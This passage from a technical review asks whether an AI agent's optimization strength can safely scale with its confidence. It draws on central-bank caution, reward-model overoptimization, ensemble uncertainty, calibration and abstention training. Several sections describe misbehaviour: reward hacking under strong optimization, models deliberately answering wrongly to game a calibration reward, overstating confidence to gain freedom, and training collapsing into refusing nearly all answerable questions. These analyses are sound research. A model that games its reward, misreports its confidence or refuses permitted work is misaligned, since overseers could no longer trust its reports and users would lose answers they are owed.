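Planning for the worst case can also lead to caution, as Barlevy shows by applying that rule to Brainard's problem. The bank now knows only the range of possible effects of each unit of r. The table compares the worst-case rule with maximizing expected value, again using x = 1 and an expected effect of 1. For the average loss, it treats every effect in the range as equally likely.

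| Possible effect of each unit of r | Response with the lowest average loss | Response with the lowest worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.79 | 1 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −1 to 3 | 0.43 | 0 |

As long as the policy's effect can't be negative, the full response balances the risk of doing too much against the risk of doing too little. Once the effect might be negative, doing nothing has the lowest worst-case loss, so the response drops straight from 1 to 0. Barlevy considers this jump a weakness of the worst-case rule, because the rule changes the policy completely for a tiny gain in one scenario.

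In the problem with uncertain persistence, both rules favour a stronger response. Average loss is lowest at a = 0.64, and worst-case loss is lowest at a = 0.57. Barlevy concludes that whether the response should be stronger or weaker depends on asymmetries in the environment. In Brainard's problem, inaction protects the bank from uncertainty about its policy's effects. With uncertain persistence, underreacting causes larger losses than overreacting. The choice of rule still affects how far the response should move, as the third row of the table shows, but an agent can't tell from pessimism alone whether to do more or less.

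With more than one objective, it may be unclear which response is weaker. Barlevy simplifies a model by Marc Giannoni in which the bank can lower inflation only by giving up output. Suppose a shock raises inflation by 1 point, the bank cares equally about inflation and output, and each unit of lost output lowers inflation by 1 point. The bank does best by accepting 0.5 points of inflation and losing 0.5 units of output. If each unit of lost output might lower inflation by only half a point, the worst-case rule accepts 0.8 points of inflation and a loss of 0.4 units of output in that worst case. This is a milder response to inflation, but Barlevy also describes it as stabilizing output more aggressively.

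### When others expect the caution

Dupraz and colleagues, economists at the Banque de France, identify another problem with Brainard's advice. Suppose a fall in spending would normally justify cutting interest rates by 1 point, but a central bank scales every response down to 80% because it is uncertain. If the fall surprises everyone, the bank cuts rates by 0.8 points. If each 1-point cut raises inflation by 1 point on average, inflation ends up 0.2 points below target.

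If businesses see the fall coming, they also expect the bank to do too little. They therefore expect lower inflation, which pushes inflation down. The bank then has to cut further, but again it cuts by less than needed, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version of the model, the bank ends up making the full one-point cut it wanted to avoid, and inflation is still 0.25 points below target, a worse result than if the bank had ignored its uncertainty.

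Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. The bank could avoid it by committing to respond fully to shocks that people foresee, or appointing a less cautious central banker could reduce it. The bias could also affect an AI agent that deals with people who can predict its behaviour. For example, if a negotiating agent makes smaller demands when it is unsure, the other side has a reason to keep it unsure.

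### Conditions that favour restraint

The case for milder action is therefore strongest when an agent is unsure mainly about the effects of its own actions and has a safe alternative it understands well. It also matters whether mistakes can be undone. Brainard's formula treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. Doing too little is the safer mistake when deleting files, because more can be deleted later, but the worse one when fighting a fire, because the building may be lost.

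Suppose an action is equally likely to have half or one and a half times its expected effect. The standard deviation is 0.5 times the expected effect, as in the second row of Brainard's table, but the best response depends on whether acting too strongly or too weakly does lasting harm.

| Cost of missing the target by a given amount | Best response |
|---|---|
| Ten times higher for doing too much | 0.68 |
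| The same in both directions | 0.8 |
| Ten times higher for doing too little | 1.37 |

The agent's confidence is the same in all three cases.

The last condition is whether acting provides information. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* assumes that the bank never learns the true effect of its policy. Onatski and Stock note that the usual tendency towards caution needn't hold if policymakers can learn. If there were no noise, even a small, safe change in interest rates would reveal the effect, and the bank could make an exact correction next time.

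With noise, the bank may need to take a larger step to learn the effect. Suppose its uncertainty about the effect is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A rate rise of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation for the effect only to 0.499, while a rise of 2 reduces it to 0.35. As with the untried slot machine, the value of that information depends on how many decisions remain.

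### A small dose can come from a hard search

Brainard's result gives a reason for mild action but not for weak search. His policymaker considers every possible value of r and picks the best one. With σ = 0.5, an agent that compared a million values would settle on r = 0.8, while one that compared only three might miss it. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent similarly find that when decision makers distrust their model, the distrust changes how they forecast the future but not the optimization step.

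Weaker search is a poor substitute for the smaller dose. Suppose a quantilizer's reference policy picks r uniformly between 0 and 2, and the quantilizer chooses at random from the half of those values with the lowest expected loss. If it knows that σ is 0.5, it chooses values between 0.3 and 1.3 and loses 0.30 on average. A maximizer that also knows this picks 0.8 and loses 0.20. If both wrongly believe that σ is zero, the quantilizer chooses values between 0.5 and 1.5 and loses 0.35 on average, while the maximizer picks 1 and loses 0.25. A reference policy that usually made small changes would help the quantilizer, but its mildness would then come from that policy rather than from weaker search.

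But these problems leave out the main reason for limiting search, which is that a harder search can lead an agent to errors in its model. The bank avoids this because it has only one number to choose and knows how uncertain it is about the effect of every value. An agent that compares millions of plans isn't protected in this way, and its estimate of σ may also be wrong.

The two robot tasks from the start of this report show how far Brainard's advice can help. The model used by the agent at the door predicted only half the distance its actions would move it. Suppose the agent had given equal probability to the predicted effect and to twice that effect. Brainard's formula would then have reduced its actions to 60% of their size. With the doubled effect, the agent would have overshot by 20% of the distance instead of 100%, and a full search would have found this smaller action.

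Weaker actions wouldn't have helped the robot arm with the cube, because its errors came mostly from how actions were combined. To avoid these errors, the agent would need to know which combinations its model mispredicts, or compare fewer combinations.

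## Does confidence stay accurate where strong optimization leads?

In Brainard's model, the central bank knows how uncertain the effect of its policy is. An agent with a learned world model has to estimate its uncertainty, and scaling optimization strength with confidence only helps if the agent's confidence falls where its model is wrong. Good calibration on ordinary data doesn't ensure this, because calibration is averaged over many plans, while strong optimization selects the few whose value the model overestimates.

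### Calibrated overall and wrong at the top

Suppose an agent gives every plan it considers a 90% chance of working, and 90% of the plans do work, so the agent is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose also that it ranks the plans by how much they would earn, and only 20% of the top 1% would work. The other 99% have a success rate of 90.7%, so the top 1% lowers the overall rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A tester who tries 200 plans at random would get about two from the top 1%.

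| Plans the agent compares | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% | Stated confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 84% |
| 100 | 63% | 90% | 46% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% | 20% |

Scaling optimization strength with confidence would do harm here. An agent that compares 1,000 plans because it is 90% confident will fail four times out of five, while one with a fixed limit of ten plans will succeed 84% of the time. If the agent gave the top-ranked 1% of plans a 20% chance of success instead of 90%, an ordinary calibration test would give almost the same result. But the expected earnings of those plans would fall by more than three quarters, and most of them might no longer be chosen.

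### How proxy and true reward part

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens to reward models as optimization increases. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

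The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the second formula, that ratio is about 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

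They had also rescaled each proxy's scores so that its preferences fitted the gold model's as well as possible on held-out pairs of answers. This is a simple form of calibration on ordinary data, but the two scores still diverged under optimization. The usual correction for the optimizer's curse wouldn't have been enough either. Its formula assumes that values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and if they had been, the gold score would never have fallen.

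Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data, so a designer can't use these formulas to set optimization strength by the amount of data.

The results also make KL divergence harder to use as a measure of strength, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore not suit the other. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)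 found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

The proxies in these experiments failed, but they came with no estimate of their own uncertainty. An ensemble might provide one, because its members' scores should differ on an answer that only some of them overrate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the OpenAI experiment with open models and ensembles of five. Members of an ensemble had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human judges.

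In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, taking the lowest of the ensemble's five scores did not lead to over-optimization, and neither did subtracting a multiple of their variance from their average. Using the average alone did lead to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made it perform much worse.

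In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They trained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each of these models five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On one summarizing task, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

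This variety made ensembles useful. In best-of-n sampling on the summarizing task, the summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90%.

The ensembles still failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of the answers people preferred were lists, as were about 8% of those they rejected. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble scored their quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it scored their factual accuracy.

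A variance penalty can't prevent this because members can share an error without disagreeing. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 1 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.5. The members' scores then vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.5, but the error of that average has a standard deviation of 1.02 with five members and 1.00 with 500. A search for the highest average score will find answers with a large shared error, and the members will disagree about them no more than usual.

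Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can move answers into regions where every ensemble member makes the same extrapolation error. This undermines scaling optimization strength with confidence, because the agent gets the weakest warning where its errors are largest.

The difference in data may partly explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. Their gold model was itself a reward model trained on human preferences. If it also overrated long answers or lists, that error would have appeared as an improvement in their results. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that a judge trained on the same preference data as their ensemble missed some of the decline that a separate language model, PaLM 2, detected.

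### Reward models with uncertainty in 2026

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares several common ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Each method assigns each answer a range of plausible rewards, and a preference between two answers counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. The worst case for an optimizer is a confident but wrong preference. In the comparison, the reward model's size and the model it was trained from mattered most. Most earlier researchers had started from general language models and could have done better with models already tuned to score answers.

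This advice is useful for building reward models, but *RewardUQ* measures calibration on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the example of the plans, such a test would have missed the fault in the top 1%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also tests training a language model against the scores. It estimates uncertainty by conformal calibration and uses the estimates to reweight the scores in GRPO training. On three preference datasets, it reports better calibration and less reward hacking than ordinary GRPO. But less reward hacking doesn't by itself show that the uncertainty estimates are accurate on the optimized answers, because a penalty can also reduce hacking by weakening optimization everywhere. Training also changes the answers, so the usual conformal guarantee no longer applies.

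Ensembles of reward models therefore help, but only with errors that their members don't share. They work best when the members come from different pretraining runs.

### Does disagreement track a dynamics model's errors?

Dynamics models, which predict the next state, give more varied results. Researchers who penalize disagreement usually assume that it rises with error. For example, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes disagreement and error as typically highly correlated outside the training data.

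*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this assumption on policies that had learned to exploit the model. The researchers trained policies inside an ensemble of dynamics models with no penalty for uncertainty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed the imagined runs step by step in the real simulator and compared the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the predictions by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 would mean no relation.

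For a simulated running robot, the correlation was 0.82 on data from other policies and 0.61 on the runs that exploited the model. For a hopping robot, it was 0.79 in both cases. So disagreement kept much of its value under optimization, but not reliably. The experiment compared ordinary data with only one level of exploitation, so it doesn't show whether the correlation would keep falling under a harder search.

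In newer world models, how well disagreement between models predicts their error depends on how unusual the actions are. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five models that predict features of future images. When a policy trained for the task chose the actions, disagreement among the five had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, so disagreement gave almost no information about error.

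Gillen hoped that an agent could learn a simple rule, such as being less sure the further it gets from its training data. Vakalis's results are discouraging for one version of that rule. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking of errors for the original five models, but slightly worsened it for each of two other kinds of world model when Vakalis applied the same combination without retuning. Distance alone had rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.14 with error, compared with 0.78 and 0.42 for disagreement.

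A model's uncertainty estimates can rank its errors well and still leave it far too confident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The ensemble comes from the same project as the uncertainty penalty that Li and colleagues used on real robots. Over 100 predicted steps, disagreement among the ensemble's models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with prediction error. If that disagreement were a calibrated standard deviation, about 68% of errors would be smaller than it, but only 4.6% were.

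The disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger to give the right coverage at one step and 31 times larger over 100 steps. A constant penalty weight, such as MOPO's λ, can't correct both. Singh found that a separate multiplier for each horizon brought coverage close to 68%, but only 84% of errors over 100 steps were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. A search for the best prediction is likely to find the large errors outside that range.

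Singh tested recorded movements of one robot and trained no policy, so the tests don't show how much harm the overconfidence would do. Ranking plans by uncertainty may be enough for choosing the less doubtful of two, but not for deciding how hard to search, because an agent can rank its plans correctly and still trust them all too much.

In long imagined runs, uncertainty may not even rank predictions correctly by error. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studied models that predict a compressed internal state rather than physical measurements such as joint angles. As a run continued, the ensemble's uncertainty stopped tracking the accumulated error, and the model overestimated rewards. Methods that end an imagined run when ensemble disagreement passes a threshold, such as MOReL and NEUBAY, would then let some inaccurate runs continue.

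### Why the members must be independent

The five members of the ensemble that Singh examined shared one large network and differed only in small final parts, so about 89% of each member's parameters were identical to the others'. They could disagree only about information that the shared network passed on. The published program also gave all five the same average prediction as input for the next step, which stopped their differences from building up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. In a separate test on Singh's own models, five fully independent members reached 60%, compared with 46% for members with a shared network, but that test used only four independent stretches of data.

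*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found a related problem in ensembles of Q-functions, which estimate future reward. Many algorithms train every member of the ensemble towards the same pessimistic target, such as the members' average minus their standard deviation. This can increase the estimated value of an uncertain action, even though the target is meant to be cautious.

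The reason lies in how a neural network generalizes. Training it on one action also changes its estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose an action's value depends on the uncertainty at two places, with weights of 1 and −0.8, and the members' standard deviations there are 0.5 and 1. With a shared target, the penalty is

1 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3

Subtracting a negative penalty gives the action a bonus of 0.3. If each member learns from its own target, the weights apply to that member's errors before the standard deviation is calculated. If the errors at the two places are independent, the penalty is the square root of 0.5² + 0.8², or about 0.94. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this method never turns uncertainty into a bonus.

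Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a small artificial problem, and 221 produced a bonus somewhere. Whether ensemble members shared targets also mattered on standard tasks. In the two largest mazes, 64 independent Q-functions scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the earlier method IQL. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely in the mazes, although the programs differed by only two lines of code. Ensembles that shared most of their network to save computation were also unreliable there. These were value functions, not dynamics models, but the results support the same conclusion as Singh's, that a designer can't treat disagreement as a measure of ignorance without checking what the members have in common.

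### What a language model's confidence measures

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to words or by stating a number. Preference training can make the word probabilities less accurate as a measure of confidence. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. In its main illustration, the error rose from 18.1 to 19.5 points after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but it does not tie either probability to how often the model is right.

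The paper's method, CATTO, adds a calibration term to DPO and lowered the calibration error in that illustration to 17.6. It also had lower error than plain DPO on every benchmark, including unfamiliar ones, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. These are modest changes to a model that was already poorly calibrated.

CATTO's calibration term can also reward overconfidence, because it approximates the average absolute gap between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a prediction is right 80% of the time, stating 80% gives an average gap of 0.32, while stating 100% gives only 0.2. The Brier score squares the gap, so stating 80% scores better, at 0.16 against 0.2. CATTO still improved calibration in the tests, perhaps because it also lowers confidence on rejected answers, but its loss doesn't guarantee that improvement.

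Stated confidence has a different problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) asked language models multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Later, the models saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". They hadn't known about this choice when they rated their confidence.

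Kumaran measured how often a model had higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For four models on two sets of questions, the figure was 53% to 65% when the models rated their confidence on a scale of labelled levels, and 62% to 80% when confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the answer options. The ratings were better at predicting whether a model would later stand behind its answer than whether the answer was right, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the calculated confidence, this difference was about 2 points.

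A model that withheld every answer below some level of confidence could produce the same pattern, even if its ratings reflected only evidence about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the calculated confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right. Ratings from four reasoning models also predicted commitment better than correctness.

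If stated confidence partly measures a model's readiness to commit, it is a poor basis for deciding how hard an agent should optimize, because an agent that searches harder when it reports high confidence is partly following its own inclination to act. Probabilities over answers look like a better signal, but Kumaran tested them on ordinary questions, not on answers that a search had selected.

### Testing confidence on the winners

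An experiment could settle much of this question by measuring calibration on the outputs that optimization selects. Researchers would have an agent pick the best of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more options, record its confidence in each pick, and check how many picks were good. If the success rate fell from 90% to 20% as the number of options grew, and confidence fell with it, there would be a sound basis for scaling optimization with confidence. But if confidence stayed at 90%, scaling this way would make the agent search hardest where its confidence is least accurate.

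The test needs true judgements only for the winners. With 300 winners at each strength, the standard error of the success rate would be at most about 3 percentage points, however many options each winner was chosen from. The judge should share as little training data as possible with the agent's model, since a shared error would make a bad winner look good. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with each search method, because the same KL divergence can mean different things in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

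Existing experiments cover parts of this test. The OpenAI experiments measured true reward as optimization got stronger, but not whether the reward models' uncertainty rose with their errors. *RewardUQ* measures uncertainty, but on ordinary pairs of answers. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closest, because it compares uncertainty with error on runs that exploit the model. However, it measures how well uncertainty ranks the errors, not whether it is calibrated. Conformal policy control adjusts for the shift that optimization causes, but only as far as the safe policy's data allow. Even the full test would miss failures too rare to appear among a few hundred winners.

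## Can an agent be trained to let its confidence govern its actions?

An agent could have perfectly accurate confidence and still ignore it when choosing what to do. The simplest case for training an agent to act on its confidence is a language model that can either answer a question or say it doesn't know. Developers often reward such a model for right answers and give it the same zero reward for wrong answers and for saying it doesn't know. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance, so the model learns to guess.

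### A reward with a threshold

Suppose users want an answer only if the model's chance of being right is above some threshold t. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is above t. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering scores an average of 0.5 when the model has a 90% chance of being right and −0.5 when it has a 70% chance.

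Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried this directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with a random threshold t in each prompt. This didn't work, as the model refused about equally often at all thresholds and refused too much even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

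Their better method takes the threshold out of the prompt. The model always gives an answer and a confidence p, and a separate rule withholds the answer if p is below t. The reward is an average over every possible threshold. To put the thresholds on one scale, Wu and colleagues change the three scores to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the condition for answering as it was. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally, the averages are:

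reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − p)²

reward for a wrong answer = −p²

A model that states probability p and is right with probability q therefore has an expected reward of 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. If it has an 80% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.64 for stating 80%, 0.60 for stating 100% and 0.55 for stating 50%. A rule that gives the highest expected reward for honest probabilities is called a proper scoring rule. This one also trains accuracy, because a model that states p = q gets q² on average, which rises with q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. Mehul Damani and colleagues had already used this combination in 2025 in a method called RLCR.

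On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, withholding doubtful answers raised the small trained model's ratio of right to wrong answers to about 2.2 times its level when it answered everything. The same calculation for GPT-5 gave about 1.2. Each model is compared with itself, so the small model may still have made more mistakes than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge unrelated to the training problems, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer answers. A model that is nearly always wrong can be well calibrated by nearly always reporting low confidence, which makes this result less impressive.

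### Why the prompted threshold failed

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that the first method failed because its training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards in a way that usually removes the threshold's effect. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are right and two are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9, but after rescaling its training signal is −1.73 in both cases. The threshold affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

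He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the signal for a wrong answer in this example −1.5 at t = 0.5 and −7.5 at t = 0.9. But penalties that grow without limit as t approaches 1 made training unstable, so the researchers also multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. At t = 0.9, this gradually shrinks the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1 and the reward for a wrong answer from −9 to −0.9. The model should still answer only when q is above t. When they restored the division, or kept b at 1 throughout, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold.

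Models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters were trained on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics problems and half from HotpotQA, which tests reasoning over several documents. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model refused rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged across eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

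The results for the larger model show where the skill carried over. The shortfall in this table is how far accuracy fell below the requested level, averaged over ten levels from 0% to 90%. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and a refusal 0.

| Test | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall, in points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 27.3% | 0.0 | 0.091 |
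| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 0.9 | 0.258 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 47.1% | 7.2 | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge | 20.0% | 20.9 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified, factual knowledge | 8.3% | 36.8 | −0.132 |

The model met its targets on AIME even though it could solve only about a quarter of the problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures. However, its training had included mathematics but not the bare recall of facts. On the two factual tests, it would have scored higher by refusing every question. An agent with the same weakness would act on its confidence properly in familiar kinds of tasks and too boldly in others, which is nearly the reverse of what supporters of tying optimization strength to confidence want.

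On SimpleQA Verified, RLCR had almost the same shortfall but a worse score, −0.311. When all questions were pooled, the new method had a smaller shortfall than RLCR at both model sizes, but a higher score only at the larger size. Neither method noticeably reduced accuracy when the models had to answer.

### When refusal takes over

The same kind of reward can also teach a model to refuse nearly everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen when three conditions hold: answering every question loses points on average, refusing is one of the model's actions, and the model decides whether to answer through a limited internal signal that all questions share.

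Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy half of the questions and a 20% chance on the hard half. If it answers everything, it averages 0.5 points on the easy questions and −3 on the hard ones, or −1.25 overall. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But training adjusts parameters that affect all the questions, so the losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

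The reward for answering easy questions has little influence once the model rarely answers, so the model may not recover even after it has stopped answering the hard ones. If a is its probability of answering, every update to that probability contains the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because its pull towards the starting model contains the same factor and also fades. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −1.25 towards zero, so a developer watching it would think training was going well.

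GRPO's rescaling makes things worse here too. Once a group contains at most one attempt among many refusals, a wrong attempt gets the same training signal regardless of the penalty's size. The effective penalty becomes 1, which moves the confidence threshold for attempting an answer to 50%.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with trivia questions, using a training mixture built to meet the first condition. They followed 500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers made it answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering also collapsed within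 ten steps, stayed low for roughly 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions, but this was a single run.

They fix this by making the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, then applying the threshold only when people use it. Because the model can't stop answering, the signal never disappears. After this training, the share of questions the smaller model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers read its confidence from its internal state with a simple trained probe and didn't test confidence stated in words. Stated confidence may behave differently, since Kumaran found that it partly measures commitment.

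He and colleagues trained refusal as an action without such a collapse. One possible reason is that a tenth of their prompts had a threshold of zero and many others had low ones, so answering was often worthwhile. Che and colleagues make a similar point about earlier successes, which used a penalty of only 1 and may have used data on which answering every question was worthwhile. Training refusal directly is therefore possible, but success depends on the mix of questions in a way that it doesn't with a mandatory confidence report.

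### Paying too much for honesty

Rewarding calibration alone can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a model earns 1 minus its Brier score and has a 30% chance of answering correctly. It earns 0.79 on average if it tries its best and reports 30% confidence, but 1 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can occur on practical datasets, where models do it selectively. They prove that a reward for correctness removes the incentive if it is weighted at least as heavily as the Brier score. Wu's and Damani's rewards weight the two equally. Che and colleagues recommend weighting correctness more heavily, because with equal weights a model that is always wrong and always reports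 0% confidence gets no signal to improve.

Tan and colleagues also construct proper scoring rules that penalize overstated and understated confidence differently. One gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 80%, stating 90% lowers the expected score by 0.039 compared with stating 80%, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.019. Under the Brier score, the reduction is 0.01 in either case. Both rules give the highest expected score for stating the true probability, but the first gives a model that can't be perfectly calibrated an incentive to err towards understatement. Designers might prefer this when an agent's confidence controls what it may do.

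Even a proper scoring rule stops rewarding accurate reports if high confidence brings other benefits. Suppose an agent earns 2cq − c² for reporting confidence c, plus B × c because higher confidence gives it more freedom to collect reward later. Its best report is then c = q + B/2, so with B = 0.2 it gains most by overstating its confidence by 10 percentage points. Designers can avoid this by basing the agent's reward on the actual results of whatever its confidence permits, as the threshold reward does.

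### Handing over single steps

An agent's mistake can spoil the steps that follow. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) lets a cheap language model pass individual steps to a more capable one. The cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The program then calculates how improbable the action's words were, on average, according to that model. If the average exceeds a threshold, the stronger model reasons afresh and chooses the action instead. The researchers used 100 practice episodes to set the threshold so that the stronger model would take over about five times per episode.

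In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Qwen3-80B handed about 15% of its steps to Qwen3-480B and succeeded in 79.0% of episodes. The larger model alone succeeded in 79.3%. Running the pair cost $15.39, compared with $52.44 for the larger model alone.

Most of this benefit may come from the stronger model's help, however the steps it takes over are chosen. Handing over steps at random gave a success rate of 76.0%, which is within statistical noise of 79.0%. In MiniGrid, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, Qwen3-80B succeeded 85.5% of the time alone, 93.0% when GPT-5.2 took over steps at random, and 95.0% when the steps were chosen by uncertainty. Choosing steps by uncertainty beat choosing them at random in every combination of models and tasks, but usually not by much.

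The signal is also only a rough guide to which steps are mistaken. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps as sensible or mistaken. Their most-used score rated a mistaken step as more uncertain than a sensible one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ALFWorld, most requests for help came after the small model was already in a bad position, which limits their use if the damage is permanent.

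In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) add a rule for when to stop reasoning. They noticed that a model often settles on an action early and then keeps reasoning, which can make it more confident without improving the action. Its uncertainty then falls below the threshold that would trigger a request for help. To prevent this, a small probe reads the model's internal state and ends the reasoning once the choice has stabilized. On three of the four tasks, this reduced reasoning by 43% to 65% compared with deferral alone.

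They choose the stopping threshold and the deferral threshold together by testing pairs of settings on complete episodes. With 90% probability, the chosen pair keeps average reward above a floor and requests for help within a budget, provided that new episodes come from the same source as the tested ones. If no pair passes, the small model acts alone. That default suits a company trying to limit its bills, but an agent that can do serious harm should ask for more help when the tests fail.

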